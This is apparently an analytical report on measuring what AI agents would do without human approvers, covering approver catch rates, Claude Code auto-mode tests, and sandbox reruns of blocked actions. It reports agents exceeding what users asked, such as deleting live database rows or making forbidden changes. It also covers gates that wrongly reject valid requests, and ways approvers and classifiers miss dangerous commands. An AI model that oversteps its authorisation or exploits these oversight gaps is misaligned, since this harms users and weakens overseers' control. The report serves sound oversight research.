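Here J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the learner's choice differs from the expert's in the situations the expert reaches.

For an approval log, the "expert" is the agent with its approver, and the "learner" is the same agent alone. If the approver reviews every step and changes every choice she disagrees with, ε is her intervention rate. The theorem doesn't depend on how the learner was trained, so it can apply to a language model that never learned to copy the approver. It requires that the harm from each step be limited and that the approver always make the same choice in the same situation.

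*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε × (1 − ε)^(t − 1). If the learner never recovers, that step and all later ones are bad, a total of T − t + 1. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every t gives the expected number of bad steps. The table shows this number for an agent that makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps.

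| Steps in the task | Bad steps if a person corrects each mistake at once | If each mistake spoils at most 3 steps | If the agent never gets back on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | Up to 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | Up to 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | Up to 1.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1 | Up to 3 | 37.2 |

A task with ten times as many steps needs ten times as many corrections, but without those corrections it has about 70 times as many bad steps. The growth slows in very long tasks because the number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps.

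The formula is an upper limit, and most systems may do much better, but some programs show this kind of growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. When it always receives the correct previous item, it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. When it has to use its own predictions, the formula they give implies about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100. An approver who corrects every step has the same effect as supplying the correct previous item.

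The cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps if mistakes are easy to recover from. Ross and colleagues give a second limit for this case:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u × T × ε.

The new term, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could return to a normal situation within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task. This is often true in driving. A car that brakes late but hits nothing is soon back in ordinary traffic, which is one reason a simulation of a few seconds can be useful. If the expert can't undo the damage, u can be as large as the number of remaining steps, and the added cost can again grow with the square of the task's length.

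In this second formula, ε has to be measured in the situations the learner reaches by itself. It can't be calculated from the approval log, because the approver's corrections changed the situations the agent faced. A retailer with a 4 per cent intervention rate can't assume the rate would stay the same once the corrections stop, even if every mistake is easy to undo.

Recovery matters even more for continuous choices, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a case in which small deviations grow by at least about 6 per cent per step until they reach a cap. At that rate, a deviation would be about 20 times as large after 50 steps.

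To train the program better, Ross and colleagues let it act, recorded the situations it reached, and asked the expert what to do in them. They then retrained it on the expert's answers and repeated the process. An organisation could measure its agent's errors with a similar test, in which the agent continues from its own uncorrected work and the approver judges each later step without changing it.

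### After an approver corrects a draft or a command

A correction can make an agent's later steps look safer than they would have been without it, as with the £300 refund that an approver cut to £40. If the approver changes £180 to £40 in a draft email, the £40 refund that follows appears in the log as a success.

Commands can be more dangerous because the same words do different things in different places. Suppose an agent asks to connect to the retailer's live database, and the approver sends it to a test copy instead. The agent's next ten commands delete old records, and all of them work as intended. The log would show ten harmless commands, and an analyst who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong, but on the live database they could have deleted real customers' orders.

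The retailer can at least separate the proposals up to and including the first intervention in a task from those after it. The earlier ones started from situations that the agent had reached without a correction. If the approver changes or blocks 4 per cent of proposals at random, a 20-step task has on average about 14 earlier proposals and 6 later ones, and a 50-step task has about 22 and 28. A much lower error rate among the later proposals would suggest that the corrections were helping, although the later steps of a task might also be easier.

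### A simulator for email, payments and customers

Some parts of Waymo's method carry over easily. The retailer would need to save the agent's exact version and everything the agent had read before the intervention, including the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls. It could then let the agent continue in a simulated shop that moves no real money and sends no real emails.

Payments are probably the easiest part to simulate, because they follow written rules. The simulator would need account balances, refund limits and fees, and would have to reproduce delays and failures such as a bank rejecting a transfer. It could then check whether the shop had paid more than it owed, much as Waymo's simulator checks whether two paths overlap. There is no such simple test for an email. Someone would have to decide in advance whether a misleading promise counts as harm if the customer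 never relies on it.

Customers are the hardest part to simulate because their recorded replies respond to what the approver allowed. A customer who wrote "thank you" for £40 might have kept quiet about £180, or sent the difference back. If the customer was owed £40 and 70 per cent of customers would keep the extra £140, the expected loss is £98. If that share could be between 50 and 90 per cent, the loss is between £70 and £126. Reporting this range would be more honest than giving every simulated customer the same fixed response, and the retailer could narrow it by studying what customers did after past overpayments. But the log contains only 6 harmful refunds, so the retailer has far less evidence than Waymo had for braking and swerving.

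The retailer should also simulate customers' reactions when the first check finds nothing wrong. A refund for the right amount could still lose a customer if the message is rude, and a correct refusal could lead the customer to dispute the charge with their bank. A simulator that modelled customers only after finding an overpayment would miss both problems.

Waymo had to predict other people's behaviour for a few seconds, while a customer may take weeks to complain, and staff and banks may act in the meantime. Longer simulations are harder to get right because their results depend more on invented behaviour. *TeraSim* (2025), which simulated all the surrounding traffic, estimated that a driving program called Autoware Universe would crash about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the program perfect information about nearby objects, so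 the estimate leaves out mistakes in detecting them. The program may be that bad at planning, or the simulated traffic may be unusually hard to drive in, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

The retailer could use a short simulation to check whether a blocked payment would have broken a refund limit or gone to the wrong account. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's environment would give better evidence of what its software tools would have done, but the retailer would still need a model of the customer.

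## Coding agents: how often approvers catch a bad command

An organisation that can't simulate what a blocked action would have done can test the approver instead. If it knows her catch rate, it can estimate from the harm she let through how much the agent would have done alone. Anthropic has published such a test for Claude Code, a coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

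### Approval rates for commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex, which is plausible, but the two rates don't prove it. Most commands are routine, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design. Users may also have less to go on when they approve commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on one line.

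The 97 per cent figure also leaves out commands that users no longer review. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had a very broad rule, such as one that allows any Python program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed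 115, and found scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. It warns designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 test sessions

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tried the same commands on auto mode, which replaces the human approver with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked.

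| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15 per cent of the bad commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

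People blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. The drop could be fatigue, but those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

Anthropic published these figures, which are its own and come from a test environment, to support making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent.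 He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### From a catch rate to a standalone error rate

Let c be the approver's catch rate, and let h be the share of all proposals that ran as written and did harm. If s is the standalone error rate, a share 1 − c of the bad proposals gets past her, so h = s × (1 − c). Rearranging gives

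standalone error rate = h / (1 − c).

The table applies this to an agent that makes 10,000 proposals, 200 of them bad.

| Catch rate | Bad proposals stopped | Harmful actions in the log | h | Standalone rate as a multiple of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 27 | 173 | 1.73% | 1.16 |
| 89% | 178 | 22 | 0.22% | About 9 |
| 95% | 190 | 10 | 0.10% | 20 |

The agent is equally bad in every row, but its log looks safest under the most careful approver, who catches 95 per cent of its mistakes and so keeps them out of the log. The careless approver's log gives a nearly accurate picture of the agent, but this approver lets through 163 more harmful actions than the most careful one.

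The same applies when software replaces the approver. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. If the classifier does stop 89 per cent of bad commands, logs made after the switch will show much less harm than older ones. A manager who compares them could conclude that the agent has become safer, when in fact more of its bad commands are being blocked.

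High catch rates also make the correction unreliable. If an approver catches 95 of 100 planted mistakes, her true catch rate could reasonably be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent, so the multiple could be from 9 to 46. A short log may also contain no harm. If an agent makes 20 bad proposals and she has a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, there is a 36 per cent chance that she stops all 20. The formula then multiplies zero by 20 and gives a standalone error rate of zero.

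The log rules out some catch rates. The audit showed that the refund approver's catch rate can't be above 87 per cent. If it were 89 per cent, she would have stopped about 49 bad proposals, but she stopped only 40 proposals in total.

### Planted commands and natural mistakes

The formula requires the catch rate for the agent's own mistakes, but a planted test measures the rate for invented ones. The two rates can differ. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post from Anthropic, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee had asked for. The multiple would be about 18 with the artificial cases and about 6 with the real ones, though some of that gap may be due to the different kinds of action.

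In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Natural mistakes often look like part of the task, whereas a clearly dangerous command during routine work may stand out. Real users might therefore catch even fewer than 13.6 per cent of an agent's own mistakes. But they might also catch more, because they know their projects and would have to repair the damage.

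The 52 real cases also have a selective labels problem. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier misses the same dangerous actions as people, its true miss rate is higher than 17 per cent.

Some dangerous commands can't be recognised from their text. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a project's settings could make it delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 102 tasks in which a tool hid a harmful action, each paired with a safe task that used exactly the same command. With Claude Code's auto mode, using an OpenAI model as the classifier, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. An approver model that read the whole conversation stopped more of the harm, but it also blocked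 61.8 per cent of the safe tasks. When the researchers first ran each command in a disposable copy and showed the model its effects, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0 per cent of the safe ones.

People also have difficulty judging a command's effect from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A test that plants only obvious dangers would overstate how often approvers catch commands like these. For a given amount of observed harm, it would therefore also overstate the agent's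 standalone error rate.

### Fatigue, severity and late harm

A single catch rate gives the right count of mistakes only if the test cases are planted under the same conditions in which real mistakes occur. Suppose an approver catches 90 per cent of bad proposals when she is fresh and 50 per cent when she is tired, and the agent makes half its mistakes in each period. Overall she catches 70 per cent and misses 30 per cent, so the agent's standalone error rate is 3.3 times h, the rate of mistakes that get past her. A manager who plants test cases only in the morning, when she is fresh, would measure a 90 per cent catch rate and multiply h by 10 instead.

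Giving approvers fewer actions to review could raise their catch rate on the ones they do review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer saw every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the 64 per cent of actions it scored as riskiest, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real approvers.

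The catch rate also varies with the type of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They blocked 12 per cent of the calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but 79 per cent of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. The multiple would be 1.1 for the calls and 4.9 for the posts. This study isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because an unrequested phone call isn't really a dangerous command.

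Yan also found that the catch rate depends on the design of the approval system. A separate group first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money, and most of their rules told the agent to ask each time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour, mainly because its members approved more of it when asked.

The people who reviewed every action also blocked about 6 per cent of the actions the task required. Because 7 of the 18 actions were bad, about 87 per cent of their blocks were still correct. If only 1 action in 100 were bad and they blocked good and bad actions at the same rates, about 9 per cent of their blocks would be correct. So an approver can catch a respectable share of bad actions even if most of her blocks are unnecessary.

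Differences in severity matter most when an organisation wants to estimate losses. Suppose 10,000 refunds include 100 overpayments of £20 and 20 frauds of £1,000. The approver catches 30 per cent of the overpayments and 95 per cent of the frauds, so 70 overpayments and 1 fraud go through, losing £2,400. Her overall catch rate is 41 per cent, and from the 71 harmful refunds that went through, the formula correctly estimates that the agent proposed 120. But applying the same multiple to the £2,400 gives about £4,100, far below the £22,000 the agent would have lost without an approver. The retailer has to correct each type of mistake separately and then add up the losses.

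All of these calculations also assume that someone has found the harm that did occur. An exposed password may cause no visible trouble for months, and a company may never trace a later break-in to the command that exposed it. If people eventually notice only a share d of the harm, the formula becomes

standalone error rate = observed h / [d × (1 − c)].

When d is one half, the true rate is twice the estimate. Planting bad proposals tests the approver, not the people who look for damage afterwards, so it doesn't measure d.

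### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, which avoids the problem of artificial commands. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level it tested.

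Users chose their own mode, however, possibly because of the work they were doing. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm, even if the approvers were good. But Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, which could give it more chances to do harm. That would make auto mode's lower figure more impressive.

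The flagging step creates a different problem, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has a million sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety system flags all 63 in both. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions, the share with serious harm is 6.3 per cent. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because it is more sensitive to minor problems there, the share is 2.4 per cent. Serious harm would be equally common in both modes, and the whole gap would come from the number of sessions flagged without serious harm.

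The planted test implies a larger gap than the one Anthropic found. If the agent made the same mistakes in both modes, people who missed 86.4 per cent of them would let through nearly eight times as much harm as a classifier that missed 11 per cent. Anthropic's figures, 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, differ by a factor of 2.6. Real users may catch far more than the testers did, the classifier may do worse on natural mistakes, or the selection of sessions may have distorted the comparison.

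Anthropic could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the mode to users who agree to take part, then checking a random sample of all their sessions for harm. The change of default in August allows a weaker test. Many users who had never chosen a mode switched at about the same time, so an analyst could compare their sessions before and after, provided the underlying model didn't change too.

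### Disagreement about what counts as risky

A catch rate also depends on who decides which proposals are bad. Turan tested agreement between reviewers on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many difficult cases. Three language-model reviewers, instructed to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer, labelled each action as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Because the reviewers were not people, the result is only a rough guide to how people would differ.

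Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. This statistic is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so it is 0 if the reviewers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. A value of 0.52 is usually called moderate. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well, at 0.71 on a similar measure for pairs, but the cautious and pragmatic ones reached only 0.42.

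The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The share that shouldn't run without approval would therefore be 64 per cent by the first standard and 30 per cent by the second. If a retailer lets a strict manager choose the planted mistakes and a lenient auditor count the harm, c and h are based on different definitions of a bad refund, and the formula gives a meaningless answer. The retailer should write down one definition before measuring either.

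### Testing the approvers

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks include such tests in the evidence they keep about each agent. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. It defines five tiers of autonomy, including T2, where a person approves every important action, and T3, where the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

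To claim T2, a bank would have to show that its approvers actually review the proposals. The evidence would include how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen names the account or file that the action would affect. If the log shows that people consistently approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 regardless of its settings. An approval rate close to 100 per cent helps an agent earn promotion under the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, but here it could be a sign that supervision has failed.

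Since a good agent could produce the same log, the most useful part of the proposal is habituation testing. The bank occasionally adds a proposed action that is materially wrong but harmless, records whether the approver notices, and intercepts it before it takes effect. Unlike AWS's planted cases, these test the approver rather than the agent.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which log patterns show careful review, or whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish staff. Approvers who know about the tests may pay more attention, which is a benefit, but the measured catch rate may then apply only while the tests continue.

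The retailer could check its own test against other evidence. Suppose it plants 100 wrong refunds and the approver catches 60. With h at 0.6 per cent, the formula gives a standalone error rate of 1.5 per cent, or 15 bad proposals in 1,000. Six of those ran, so she must have stopped the other 9, and the remaining 31 of her 40 interventions were unnecessary. But in the earlier example, an investigator found that 22 to 30 of the 40 stopped refunds would have been wrong, which implies a catch rate of 79 to 83 per cent. The planted refunds may have been harder to spot than the agent's own mistakes. Or the audit may have missed some harmful refunds, since a catch rate of 60 per cent would fit the investigator's findings if about 15 to 20 had gone through instead of 6.

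## A sandbox experiment: rerunning agents from the point of intervention

A planted test measures how good the approver is, but the retailer still has to infer what her interventions prevented. It can find out more directly by saving a copy of the agent's environment before she intervenes, then running the blocked action in the copy. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested this kind of rerun, mostly on coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage. They also worked out which changes to an agent can be judged from an organisation's existing log and which need new runs.

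### Agreeing, stopped and continuing episodes

In their setting, a second AI model scores how risky each proposal looks, and a gate uses the score to decide what happens to it. To judge a new gate, an analyst applies its rule to the recorded proposals in each episode, up to the first step where the old and new rules differ. There are three possible results:

- In an *agreeing* episode, both rules make the same decision at every step, so the recorded outcome is also the outcome under the new rule.
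- In a *stopped* episode, the new rule would end the task at some step. The agent would do nothing afterwards, so only the harm it had already done counts.
- In a *continuing* episode, the new rule would make a different decision and the agent would carry on from there. The log has no record of what it would do next.

The harm rate under the new rule is therefore

P(agreeing and harmful) + P(stopped, with harm before the stop) + P(continuing and harmful).

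A good enough log supplies the first two terms but not the last. It supplies even those two only if nothing else about the system changes and knowing about the new rule doesn't change how the agent behaves.

The organisation also has to decide how to count a stopped task. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task that does no further harm. This may underestimate the harm, because an unfinished task can cause problems later. In one of their logs, the new gate would have stopped 37.2 per cent of episodes before any harm, and the estimated harm rate was 3.9 per cent. If more than about 16 per cent of those stopped episodes later led to harm, the true rate would be above 10 per cent.

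### Why a strict log can't settle a looser rule

Suppose an agent has been running without any checks, and its owner wants to add a gate that ends the task at the first risky proposal. In each episode, the gate would either agree with the log throughout or stop the task, so the existing log can be enough to evaluate it. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise organisations to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe, then use them to evaluate stricter gates.

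Removing an approver is a change in the opposite direction. Wherever she intervened, the new rule would run the agent's original proposal and let the agent carry on, so every episode with an intervention is a continuing one. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing a gate that blocks everything with one that allows everything. The old gate's log would look the same whether a hidden fault made the agent's action harmful in 10 or 90 per cent of cases.

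An episode can also continue under a stricter rule if the rule refuses an action and lets the agent try something else. Zhao and colleagues call this a retry gate, and an approver who rejects a refund with a reason has much the same effect. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that no one can tell from a log without any blocks how well such a gate would work. The proof uses two systems that behave identically when every action runs, but after a block, one finishes safely and the other proposes a new forbidden action.

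### Bounds for 500 whole tasks

Suppose the retailer logs 500 episodes, each covering one customer's complaint. The approver intervened in 75 of them, and 9 of the other 425 ended in harm. If her presence didn't otherwise affect the agent, those 425 would have ended the same way without her. The 75 could all have ended well or all ended in harm, so for the agent alone

lower bound = 9 / 500 = 1.8 per cent

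upper bound = (9 + 75) / 500 = 16.8 per cent.

These bounds describe how whole tasks would end, while the earlier ones covered single proposals. The upper bound counts as harmful all 75 episodes in which the approver stepped in, so it also allows for mistakes that multiply when nobody corrects them. The bounds don't depend on how those episodes actually ended, because the approver's corrections affected the result.

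Harm that came before her first intervention counts toward the lower bound, because the agent would have done it anyway. Suppose 6 of the 75 episodes ended in harm, and the log shows that in 4 of them the harm came before she intervened. The lower bound then rises to 13 in 500, or 2.6 per cent. We can't raise the bound this way if the log records only whether an episode was harmful.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of episodes with an intervention, here 15 per cent, and it grows as tasks get longer. The table assumes that these complaints take 10 steps each and that an intervention is equally likely at every step.

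| Steps in the task | Episodes without an intervention | Gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 15 points |
| 20 | 72% | 28 points |
| 40 | 52% | 48 points |
| 80 | 27% | 73 points |

Real interventions may cluster at particular steps, which slows this decline. Zhao and colleagues recorded 600 episodes of up to 40 steps and applied a retry gate to the log. The gate would have left 77 per cent of episodes unaffected after one step and 57 per cent after 40, so more than half of the affected episodes were affected at the first step. At 40 steps, the harm rate under this gate could be anywhere from 4.3 to 47.3 per cent. For a gate that ended the task instead, the harm rate calculated from the log was 4.3 per cent at every length from 15 steps up, or at most 6.7 per cent if all the episodes with lost outcomes were harmful.

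### Two retry gates tested on 7,200 episodes

In the main experiment, an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model carried out tasks by typing shell commands. An episode counted as harmful if the agent ran a command that broke the sandbox's rules, for example by using the network or changing files outside two permitted folders. Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 episodes in which every command ran, and the agent broke a rule in 34 per cent of them. They saved a copy of the sandbox before every step with a high risk score.

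They then considered two retry gates. Gate 1 would have refused at least one command in 14 per cent of the episodes, and the stricter gate 2 in 41 per cent. For each of these episodes, the researchers did the following:

1. They restored the copy of the sandbox from just before the first refusal and rebuilt the agent's conversation from the log.
2. They refused the command and let the agent continue with the gate switched on.
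3. They recorded whether the agent broke a rule by the end of the episode.

The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results of live tests, in which each gate ran on the same 7,200 tasks from the start.

| Estimate of the harm rate | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4 to 34.5% | 10.0 to 45.1% |
| Log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| **Live test** | **28.8%** | **16.5%** |
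| Treat each refusal as the end of the task | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Delete the refused commands and keep the rest of the episode | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The reruns came within 1 percentage point of the live result for both gates, and none of the three shortcuts did. Treating a refusal as the end of the task underestimated the harm because some agents did harm afterwards. Deleting the refused commands overestimated it, so agents must have done less harm after a real refusal than they did in the rest of the recorded episode. An analyst of an approval log could make a similar mistake by restoring the blocked refund and assuming that every later step would have stayed the same.

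These errors could change whether a gate was approved. Zhao and colleagues set a rule that approved a gate only if they could be 95 per cent confident that harm was at most 25 per cent, and equally confident that the agent completed at least 37 per cent of its tasks. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns added, the rule rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, as it did on the live results. Taken at face value, the figures that treated a refusal as the end of a run would have led to the wrong decision on both gates.

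Reruns helped even more with a weaker agent, built on a 14-billion-parameter model. Based on the log alone, its harm rate could have been anywhere from 2.3 to 42.2 per cent. The reruns gave 2.9 per cent, close to the 3.0 per cent found in the live test. In a simulated airline booking service, the reruns and the live test both gave a harm rate of about 50 per cent.

However, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted in all four comparisons. For gate 1, the difference was probably not due to chance. An error of 0.8 points matters little when the harm rate is 28 per cent, but it would be serious for a refund agent that is supposed to go wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

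### What the reruns cost

The reruns for both gates took 31,706 calls to the agent, 15 per cent of the 204,875 calls in the full live tests. This comparison overstates the reruns' advantage, because a smaller live test would have been enough. When Zhao and colleagues drew random subsets of the live results, about 2,230 episodes per gate were enough to get both decisions right roughly 90 per cent of the time. The reruns took half as many calls as a live test of that size.

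But recording the original log took another 102,779 calls. If the log hadn't already existed, the smaller live test would have taken about half as many calls as the log and reruns together. An organisation with an approval log has already done that recording, but it probably hasn't saved copies. In this experiment, the copies took up about 61 megabytes per episode, and each took about 3 seconds to save.

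For an organisation deciding whether to remove an approver, the main advantage of reruns may be safety, because a live test would expose real customers to any actions the approver would have stopped.

### What the log has to record

In these experiments, the most useful detail in the log was when harm occurred. Using 300 episodes with this timing recorded, Zhao and colleagues could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm under a stopping gate was at most 6.4 per cent. Without the timing, the upper limit rose to 15.9 per cent, because some of the recorded harm might have come before the stop. In a repeat with 1,000 episodes, the limits were 5.1 per cent with the timing and 11.1 per cent without it.

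An analyst can sometimes recover the timing later. In the airline tests, the researchers did this for all 1,200 episodes by running their automatic harm check on the recorded tool calls. This wouldn't work with Claude Code's default logs, which leave out the arguments of each call.

The log must also identify the exact agent that produced it. When the researchers gave the same model the same inputs and random seeds, it reproduced all 99 of the episodes they tested. A new model reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced only 2 after a change to the low-level software that ran it, and only 1 after a change to its numerical precision. A harmless change of wording also counts as a mismatch, so these results don't show that the new model was more dangerous. But with the new model, every episode became a continuing one, so the old log alone provided no information about its harm rate.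 This supports the Cloud Security Alliance's rule that changing the underlying model restarts the evaluation.

What the agent is told about its supervision matters too. On 400 tasks, a stopping gate ended 153 episodes when the agent's instructions didn't mention it and 181 when they did. The agent did harm in 10 episodes either way. The researchers don't claim that the agent understood the announcement and reacted to it, because any change to its instructions might alter its behaviour. Whichever explanation is right, the retailer has a problem if the refund agent's instructions say that a person reviews every payment and it deletes that sentence when it removes the approver. Even the 425 untouched episodes then don't show for certain what the agent would do alone.

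### Two other tests with gates on and off

Ray ran a small local model on a security benchmark with and without gates. With a strict gate, attacks on the agent succeeded in 4 of 949 episodes, down from 45, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of the agent's actions, and task success fell from 25 to 18 per cent. On a separate set of 389 matched tasks, 34 ended badly only without the strict gate and 5 only with it. For a lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22.

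Ray takes the failures that occurred only with a gate as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. This is plausible, but some of those failures could be due to chance. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran the same agent twice on 50 airline tasks, once through the experiment's own software with every gate switched off. Seven tasks succeeded only in one run and seven only in the other. So one pair of runs can't show what a gate did on a particular task, although totals over many tasks can show its overall effect.

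Im's main experiment used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. In 60 of 540 episodes with the gates off (11.1 per cent), agents changed the database when they should have refused. The rate was 19.3 per cent on airline tasks and 0.8 per cent on retail tasks, possibly because the airline tasks included many more requests that the policy forbids. These are direct measurements of agents working alone, which an approval log can't provide.

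Three gates checked proposed changes, requested corrections and could end the task. Switching them on didn't significantly reduce the forbidden changes. In two retail episodes that Im examined closely, the gates rejected valid requests because the checking model received only a shortened record of the conversation. In one, the order's status came 950 characters into a tool's reply, but the software had cut the reply off at 800. An analyst who counted each rejection as a prevented mistake would have judged the agent to be worse than it was. A human approver can also reject a valid request if her screen cuts off the delivery record.

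### Running the retailer's blocked proposals

The retailer could use reruns to find out how its 75 open episodes would have ended. The software would save a copy of the environment whenever a proposal entered the queue, and keep the one saved before the first intervention in each episode. Later, the retailer would restore that copy, run the agent's original proposal and let the agent finish the task without an approver. It would need only one copy per episode, because without the first intervention, the later ones would not have happened in the same form.

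Suppose 21 of the 75 reruns end in harm. The estimate for the agent alone is then (9 + 21) / 500, or 6 per cent. The retailer could also rerun a random sample of the 75, and Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the smallest number of runs that could settle such a question. For a test that approves an unsafe agent at most 5 per cent of the time and a safe one at least 95 per cent of the time, the formula is

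minimum average number of runs = 2.65 / [p × ln(p / r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))].

Here p is the true harm rate in the runs, and r is the harm rate at which the agent would just reach the retailer's limit. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, or 50 harmful episodes in 500. Since 9 are already known, the agent reaches the limit if 41 of the 75 open episodes are harmful, so r is 55 per cent. If p is 28 per cent, the test needs at least about 18 reruns. A live test that ignored the log would need at least about 260 episodes, because p would be 6 per cent and r 10 per cent. The calculation treats the log's figures as exact and the episodes as independent, so a real test would need more episodes.

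More reruns are needed when the sandbox copies are imperfect. If the harm rate in the reruns could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, r falls to 45 per cent and the minimum rises to about 45 reruns. With a stricter limit of 7 per cent, the agent could have at most 26 harmful episodes among the 75, or 35 per cent. An error of 10 points is larger than the gap between 28 and 35 per cent, so no number of reruns could show that this agent met the limit.

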